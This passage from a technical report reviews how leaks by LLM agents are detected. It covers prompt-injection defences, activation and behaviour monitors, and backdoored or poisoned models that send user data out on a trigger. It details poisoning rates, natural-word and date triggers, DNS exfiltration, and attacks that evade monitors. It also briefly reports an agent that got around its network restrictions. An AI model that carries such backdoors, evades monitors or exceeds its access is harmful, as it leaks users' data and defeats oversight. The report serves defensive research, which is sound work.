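2. A second run gets the same tool results, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request. It tells the model to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it.
3. MELON saves all tool calls from these masked runs, because a masked run may follow an injected instruction several steps before the agent does.
4. It converts the calls into vectors that represent their meaning, and stops the agent if the proposed call c is too similar to any saved call h:

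cos(φ(c), φ(h)) > 0.8

Here φ(c) and φ(h) are the two vectors. In Ana's case, the masked run contains no question about a parcel. If it still produces an email to the stranger, and the agent proposes the same email, MELON raises an alarm. MELON compares only the recipients of emails, so different wording doesn't hide the match.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON against four kinds of attack on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%, but wrongly flagged nine of 97 harmless tasks, a false positive rate of 9.28%. All nine asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these tasks genuine security risks, but MELON would still block the agent when a user wants the list done.

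In a review of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% worked through the agent's written reply, which MELON does not check. It could therefore miss private data that the agent puts in an image address in its reply. It would also miss many accidental leaks. If the agent put Ben's order in an email to Ana by mistake, the masked run would have no instruction to email her and so would probably produce no matching call.

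Zhu and colleagues derive an error bound for a version that averages the results of n different neutral prompts. If harmless calls have an average similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the false positive rate is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 prompts, this is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. But the formula assumes that the prompts produce independent errors, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same text each time. Using 100 prompts would also take 100 extra runs at every step.

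Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, tested AlignmentCheck and MELON independently on three benchmarks, using GPT-4o and standard injected instructions. The last three rows come from AgentDojo tasks with no attack.

| | No defence | AlignmentCheck | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 15.6% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
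| Attack success, Agent Security Bench | 31.0% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Tasks completed | 80.4% | 77.3% | 72.1% |
| Average tokens | 8,020 | 16,438 | 53,338 |
| Average time | 5.0 seconds | 14.0 seconds | 13.8 seconds |

Agent Security Bench was the hardest benchmark for both methods. Its attackers want the agent to use tools that resemble legitimate ones, and Ji and colleagues explain that defences based on recognising intent tend to mistake these tools for harmless ones.

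Both methods almost tripled the running time. Zhu and colleagues had estimated that MELON would double the cost of using the model, but in this test it used nearly seven times as many tokens. The rate of false alarms varied with the kind of task. AlignmentCheck raised none on office and travel tasks but wrongly flagged 6.7% of banking tasks and 15% of Slack tasks. MELON wrongly flagged 5.1% of office tasks, no travel tasks, 13.3% of banking tasks and 15% of Slack tasks. Each group has only 16 to 40 tasks, so 15% of the Slack tasks is about three.

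### Comparing activations before and after outside text

An injected instruction can leave a trace inside the model before the agent acts on it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, look for this trace by recording the model's activations at the last token of its context, first with only the user's request and again after adding the outside text. They call their detector TaskTracker. It calculates

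Δ = a(request + outside text) − a(request)

where a is the set of activations. A linear classifier, which adds up the numbers in Δ with learned weights, then estimates whether the model has picked up a new task.

The researchers trained the classifier on ordinary paragraphs, some with an unrelated, harmless task inserted. It also detected jailbreaks and malicious instructions, which were absent from its training data, with an AUC above 0.99 on all six models tested. However, AUC does not measure recall at a low false positive rate.

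TaskTracker's signal depends partly on how the model interprets the text. The signal became much weaker when Abdelnabi and colleagues told the model that a passage contained instructions it should ignore. But an alarm does not show that the agent will follow the instructions, or that they involve private data.

The method takes little compute because the model only processes the text, without writing an answer. Its main drawback is that it needs access to the activations, which rules out models that another company hosts, as *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) add in *Agent-Sentry* that a developer has to train a new classifier whenever the model changes.

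### Learning what an agent normally does

A detector can also learn from logs of past sessions which tools an agent uses, in what order, and how much data they return. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how well this information can be used to detect attacks. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered the inputs to a tool, its outputs or both.

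The detector had an AUC of 0.64 when it used only tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments. Adding numerical summaries of the text in the arguments and responses greatly improved detection. The version with the highest AUC, 0.975, had a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1%. The order of calls and the volume of data were weak signals because these attacks mostly changed the content of the calls rather than the choice of tools.

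Attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as the recipient of an email, were much harder to detect. Another version of the detector, which also used the text, caught 21 of 57 (36.8%). On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the version that did best on the main dataset had a recall of 64.3% and a false positive rate of 27.4%. The results on the main dataset may also overstate the detector's accuracy, because all the attacks ran on one model while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector could have learned to recognise that one model's style.

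Zavrak found that such tests can also mislead when the same tasks appear in both the training and test data. With this overlap, the AUC without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90. The detector had learned which tools went with which task, and this would not help it with new tasks.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) turns an agent's past sessions into rules. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent normally analyses a patient's symptoms before it suggests a department, so a session that reverses this order breaks a rule. Another check covers meaning, and would flag a session in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The F1 score was 0.93 in a healthcare scenario and 0.96 in a purchasing scenario. But 300 of the 1,600 sessions in each scenario were abnormal, a far higher share than the shop would see.

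Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and Iqbal's own detector, uses learned patterns for most decisions and a language model for the rest. A small classifier allows a call, blocks it or marks it as uncertain, based on the order of the calls and the source of each argument, such as the user's message or a web page. For uncertain calls, software checks whether the recipient, account or file is known from past legitimate sessions and comes from a trusted source. The language model judges the calls that are still undecided.

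In tests on seven simulated agents, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of harmless sessions. Only 3.1% of decisions needed the judge, which took 1.2 seconds each time. The other checks took less than 10 milliseconds per session, so they could run before each call.

The trained system did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Sequeira and Iqbal tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but also stopped 35.6% of harmless sessions. Anyone who gives an agent a new job should expect many false alarms until the detector has seen enough normal examples of it. A judge needs no such examples, but its accuracy depends on its prompt. The judge alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless sessions with a carefully tuned prompt, compared with 75.5% and 82.0% with an untuned one.

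### A large read, then a message to a new recipient

Suppose the shop has logs of 10,000 normal sessions. In 20 of them, the support agent read more than 50 customer records, and in 100 it emailed an address that was not on the order. If these events were unrelated, both would occur in one session in 50,000 (0.2% × 1%). A session in which the agent reads 5,000 records and then emails a new address would therefore look very suspicious.

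The events may well be related, though. A manager might ask the agent to send a month's orders to a new accountant. If this happened in 10 of 10,000 sessions and a theft happened in one other, one in eleven alarms on the combination would be correct. That is probably acceptable for such a serious leak, since someone can check eleven alarms in a few minutes.

A theft of only Ana's record is harder to detect this way. Reading one record is normal, so only the new recipient is unusual, and an alarm on every new recipient would flag 100 harmless sessions in 10,000. Agent-Sentry could do better because it also checks where the address came from. The stranger's address came from the tracking page and isn't on the list of known recipients, so the email would probably go to the judge, which could detect that Ana never asked for the email.

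A detector's design can also limit what it catches. Zavrak's detector counts the length of a response only up to 10,000 characters, so a read of 5,000 records might look no larger than a read of 100. It summarises only the first 512 characters of each text, and it does not look for copied data from responses longer than 1,000 characters. It scores a session only after the session ends, when the email has already gone. To stop the email, the shop would need to keep a running total of the records read and check it before each message.

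### Detecting an instruction and detecting a leak

Many of these scores do not measure leaks. Abdelnabi and colleagues count pieces of outside text that contain an instruction, whether or not any data leaves. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's task, which may be to make a payment rather than leak data. Anthropic's test on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts comes closer, but it measures whether the judge blocks a call, not whether data reaches an outsider.

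A detector can score well on injected text and still fail to prevent harm. PromptGuard 2, LlamaFirewall's filter for incoming text, caught 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's own dataset with a false positive rate of 1%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a small test of the PromptGuard filter on three banking tasks. In all 12 matched pairs of runs, the agent took the same actions with and without the filter. In each setup, the injected instruction reached the agent four times, and each time the agent transferred money to the attacker. The test did not include AlignmentCheck.

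An agent's behaviour can raise an alarm even when there is no attack. In one case in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), ten models each tried four times to schedule a meeting, with no attacker involved. In 19 of the 40 runs, the agent did something it had no authority to do, such as looking up the profiles of people who had voted on a time or sending them calendar invitations. A judge should arguably flag both actions, but only the invitations send information to other people.

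*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that published defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. Later tests had similar results. Ji and colleagues raised the attack success rate against some defences up to nearly fivefold. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks also evaded detectors that compare activations.

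### Observing the agent from outside

A log of tool calls may show that an agent ran a script but not what the script did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore monitors the computer the agent runs on, using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system.

AgentSight collects two streams of information. It captures the messages between the agent and its language model inside the encryption software, where they are still readable. It also records when programs start, open files or connect to the network. To match a connection to the model response that caused it, AgentSight uses several clues:

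- **Process tree:** The agent, or a program that it started directly or indirectly, made the connection.
- **Timing:** The connection came shortly after a response from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** The model's response contains the same web address, file name or command as the system event.

Suppose the support agent's model requests a script that updates an order, and 200 milliseconds later a program started by that script contacts an unknown server. The process tree and the timing link the connection to the model's request. The request does not include the server's address, so the shop has reason to investigate.

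AgentSight then passes the combined record to a second language model, which looks for actions that don't fit the agent's task. In one demonstration, a coding agent had to download and build a program, but a hidden instruction on a web page made it send out a file listing the computer's user accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. This is only one case, and Zheng and colleagues do not report a recall or a false positive rate.

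Monitoring slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. The second model's analysis runs separately to avoid holding up the agent, so its alarm may come after the data has left.

Matching also has limits. In the ReLeak attack that used a generated file, neither the timing nor a process tree on the employee's computer would have linked the later connection from Microsoft's servers to the conversation. If an agent handles several customers at once, their requests may share a parent process and overlap in time, leaving only the arguments to tell them apart.

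Network evidence is still valuable because the agent's reply can look harmless while data leaves, as it usually did in the *Silent Egress* experiments. But a connection to an unknown server does not prove that the agent sent anything private. To confirm a leak, the shop also has to inspect the data sent.

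## Leaks caused by a poisoned model

Poisoned training data can teach an agent to leak data whenever a trigger appears. Developers can try to detect this attack both during training and while the agent is running.

Suppose someone has poisoned the old tickets that the online shop used to fine-tune its support agent. Ana asks about her parcel, the agent looks up her order, and a harmless-looking phrase in the record activates a backdoor. The agent sends her details to a stranger, though no text in the conversation told it to, and then answers her question.

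### Leaks disguised as searches

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to steal stored user data. In their scenario, an attacker publishes such a model as a specialist assistant, such as one for Alzheimer's caregivers. Each trigger consists of one to five ordinary words from that field, such as "memory" and "care". When a request contains all of them, the agent reads the user's stored data and sends it out in a web request that resembles a search for reference material.

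The agents did this for 94.3% to 98.8% of requests with a trigger, depending on the model, the subject and the number of trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, they did it for at most 0.3% of general requests. The intended victims would still be at risk, since carers use words like "memory" and "care" all the time. Scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

Zhang and Pei found that existing defences did not stop the attack. They tested software that ranks search results by relevance, along with two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. All of these examine the text that a search returns, but the outgoing request has already sent the data out by then.

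The filters could still limit further theft by blocking replies from the attacker's server that steer the conversation towards more personal details. Replies that openly asked for these details got past the ranking software and NeMo Guardrails 40.3% of the time, and past the ranking software and LLM Guard 27.1% of the time. When a trained rewriting model turned the request into a hint, the figures rose to 86.7% and 81.2%. Zhang and Pei only estimated how much data a long conversation would give away, and they call the estimate an upper bound because it assumes that users keep cooperating.

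*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that it is common. According to the paper, the attack needs an agent that can both read stored user data and contact an attacker's server, a combination developers can avoid. The paper also counts 125,000 generated examples per subject, 2,500 for each of 50 triggers. That number is easy to manage for someone who publishes a whole model but probably too large for someone who contributes to another developer's dataset.

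### Poisoned agent traces

A contributor may need far fewer examples. Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of what another agent saw and did during a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned traces from a simulated online shop. In each poisoned trace, a customer's record contained a bland privacy notice, and the agent responded by sending the customer's details to an outside server.

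The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 traces. With 100 poisoned examples (2.5%), the agent leaked data in 97.1% of tests. With 80, it leaked data in 1%, and with 40, in none. Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing agent needed at least 750 poisoned examples.

Natural-looking triggers also worked better than random-looking ones. In a web-browsing experiment with 5% poisoned data, a trigger made of ordinary prose succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking trigger of the same length. A filter for rare strings would therefore miss the more effective triggers.

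An attacker can poison a dataset without having access to it. Developers often collect traces by letting a "teacher" agent work unsupervised, and an attacker can put a prompt injection in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. If the teacher obeys, its mistake becomes a training example for the next agent. When 5% of the shop traces contained such mistakes, the new agent leaked data in every test that included the same injection, up from 17% before fine-tuning. In the browsing experiment, training data with 2.3% poison raised the rate from 41% to 91.7%.

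A leak detector on the teacher's tool calls could therefore also work as a poisoning detector. If it flagged a call, the developer could discard the trace containing it before training.

Later training did not remove the backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples, but the attack success rate stayed above 90% on customer-service tasks and at 100% on browsing tasks. They also trained a shop agent with reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. Its task completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. Leaking data does not stop the agent from finishing the customer's task, so this reward does not discourage leaks.

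### Coding agents and downloaded models

Coding agents are an attractive target because they can run commands and often have access to passwords. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code, among other malicious actions. The work comes from Microsoft's Defender researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

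Checking that the training examples solve their tasks offers little protection. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in coding agents using about 2,400 correctly solved tasks, followed by reinforcement learning.

The trigger can be a condition such as the date, rather than something that a user or an attacker types. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents sent out the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests once the system date reached 2026, and at the usual decoding setting their replies never mentioned it. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to leak a secret as soon as it had access to a command line. Someone who tested it as an ordinary chatbot would see nothing wrong. System prompts that forbade the leak failed to prevent it in all 20 trials.

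Some backdoors involve no poisoned data, so searching the training data cannot explain them. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, was enough to plant a backdoor in an agent. It also reports that leading AI agents can find the unusual edits by examining the weights.

### Which detectors still work

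The table shows how several detectors performed against agents with a planted leak. The first four rows come from Boisvert and colleagues.

| Detector | What it caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four safety models screening directly poisoned traces | 0–7.8% of poisoned examples | 0.06–51.8% |
| The same models screening traces from a compromised teacher | 0–69.3% of poisoned examples | 0–50.3% |
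| Monitor based on the weight changes from fine-tuning | 100% of malicious tasks | 97–100% |
| LlamaFirewall without AlignmentCheck, on shop tasks | No leaks | 0.3% |
| Tool-call classifier and judge (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 100% of malicious calls | 1.73% |

**Screening the data** mostly failed. The safety model that flagged 51.8% of harmless shop traces was reacting to the addresses and card numbers that such work involves. The best result, 69.3% recall with no false alarms, came from browsing traces that contained an obvious injected instruction. Even there, about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain, more than the 225 that were enough for the backdoor to start working in the direct-poisoning test.

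In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, watching the loss did not show how well the attack had worked. Four runs that differed only in their random seeds finished with losses within 0.007 of one another, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

**Testing the model** can reveal a backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to make their agents' choices more random. One 4-billion-parameter agent then made the malicious call on 1.28% of requests without the trigger. At that rate, 300 independent requests would give a 98% chance of seeing the call at least once. Reinforcement learning cut the rate to 0.66%, which lowers that chance to 86%. The tester also has to recognise the call as malicious.

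**Scanning for injected instructions** is poorly suited to these leaks, because the instruction is in the model's weights. In Boisvert and colleagues' test, LlamaFirewall scanned for prompt injections, insecure code and hidden characters, and it stopped none of the leaks on shop tasks. The result does not apply to AlignmentCheck, which might detect that nobody asked for the call that leaks the data.

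MELON reruns the agent without the user's request, so whether it detects the attack probably depends on where the trigger is. If the trigger is in Ana's order record, the second run still includes it and may produce the same malicious call, which would raise an alarm. If the trigger is in her message, the second run omits it and may not produce a matching call.

**Judging tool calls** has the best direct evidence. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor uses a small classifier to screen every call and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious call in the test, but these were all copies of one command, so the result does not show how it would handle others. At a false positive rate of 1.73%, if one call in 1,000 were a leak, only about 5.5% of flagged calls would be leaks.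 The judge should be a different model from the agent's, since a poisoned model might approve its own leak.

Haryati and Zychlinski's agent leaked at the start of every conversation in which it had a command line. If a company used that agent's logs to teach a detector what normal behaviour is, the detector would learn to treat the leak as normal.

**Checking the destination** does not depend on why the agent sends the data. An allow-list would block a request to an unknown server whether the address came from a web page or the model's weights. Zhang and Pei recommend, but did not test, allow-lists, checks for long encoded strings in outgoing requests, and a barrier between tools that read private data and tools that contact outside servers.

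The check has to cover every channel through which data can leave. Haryati and Zychlinski's agent sent its secret through domain-name lookups, and a firewall that blocked all other traffic did not stop it. A name server that answered only for approved domains did stop it, and the lookups it refused could trigger an alarm. They also recommend planting fake secrets and logging all lookups. These controls would also help with agents that have not been poisoned. Haryati and Zychlinski cite an OpenAI research agent that, during training, found it could use name lookups to get around its network restrictions and consult an outside chatbot.

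**Data labels** still work, but only partly. The rule that Kolluri and colleagues use allows a call if the context is trusted or if every recipient may read the data. The first condition is safe only if agents don't leak data without untrusted text in their context, but a poisoned model can. If the trigger were in Ana's record, the agent could email a stranger before it opened the tracking page, and the rule would allow the email. The shop would need the stricter rule, which checks the recipients of every call.

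A recipient address that appears nowhere in the user's message, the system prompt or any tool result may be another clue, because a poisoned model could have learned it during training. However, models also remember many legitimate web addresses.

Overall, the evidence supports Hu and colleagues' advice to monitor what an agent does, but that evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody has compared all these detectors on the same poisoned agents.

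### From a runtime alarm back to the training data

A runtime alarm can give the training team a bad output and the context that produced it. If the shop's monitor stops an email to a stranger, the team could investigate as follows:

1. Save the whole context, including the system prompt, the date and the list of tools, because any of these could be the trigger.
2. Replay it with fake customer data and no outside connections, using both the suspect model and the model it started from.
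3. Remove parts of the context to find out which ones the leak depends on.
4. Search the training data for the trigger and for the stranger's address.
5. Test earlier checkpoints with the saved context.

The comparison in step 2 helps distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary prompt injection. If both models leak equally often, the cause is probably in the context, unless the original model was already poisoned. The team should compare rates over many replays, because a single leak from the original model would not rule out poisoned training data. In Boisvert and colleagues' shop experiment, the injection already worked 17% of the time before the poisoned training.

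Step 3 can be quick if the trigger is in one place. In a context of 64 passages, repeatedly testing half of the remaining passages would find it in six rounds. If the trigger is two words in different passages, testing either half alone may not cause a leak, and the team would have to remove the passages one at a time. Each test needs repeating. If a backdoor works half the time, all ten replays would fail to trigger it in only about one in 1,000 tests.

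Searching Boisvert and colleagues' traces for the privacy notice would find the poisoned examples immediately. Searching for "memory" and "care" would return many harmless examples, so the stranger's address may be a better search term. If neither search works, the team can try attribution, starting from the captured output.

All of this requires the training data and old checkpoints, which a company that downloaded a finished model does not have. In three of the studies (Zhang and Pei, Pallakonda and colleagues, and Haryati and Zychlinski), the attacker is the model's publisher, who would be unlikely to help with an investigation. The company could still stop using the model and send the captured context to the site that hosts the model, so that others can test for the same backdoor.

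Researchers do not appear to have published a study in which they traced a runtime alarm to the poisoned examples, then retrained the agent without them and stopped the leak. They have shown parts of this separately. Pallakonda and colleagues caught the malicious calls with a monitor but did not trace them back to the training data. In their science-question experiment, Li and colleagues largely removed the backdoor by deleting the highest-ranked examples and retraining, but they already knew the trigger, and the model only answered questions.
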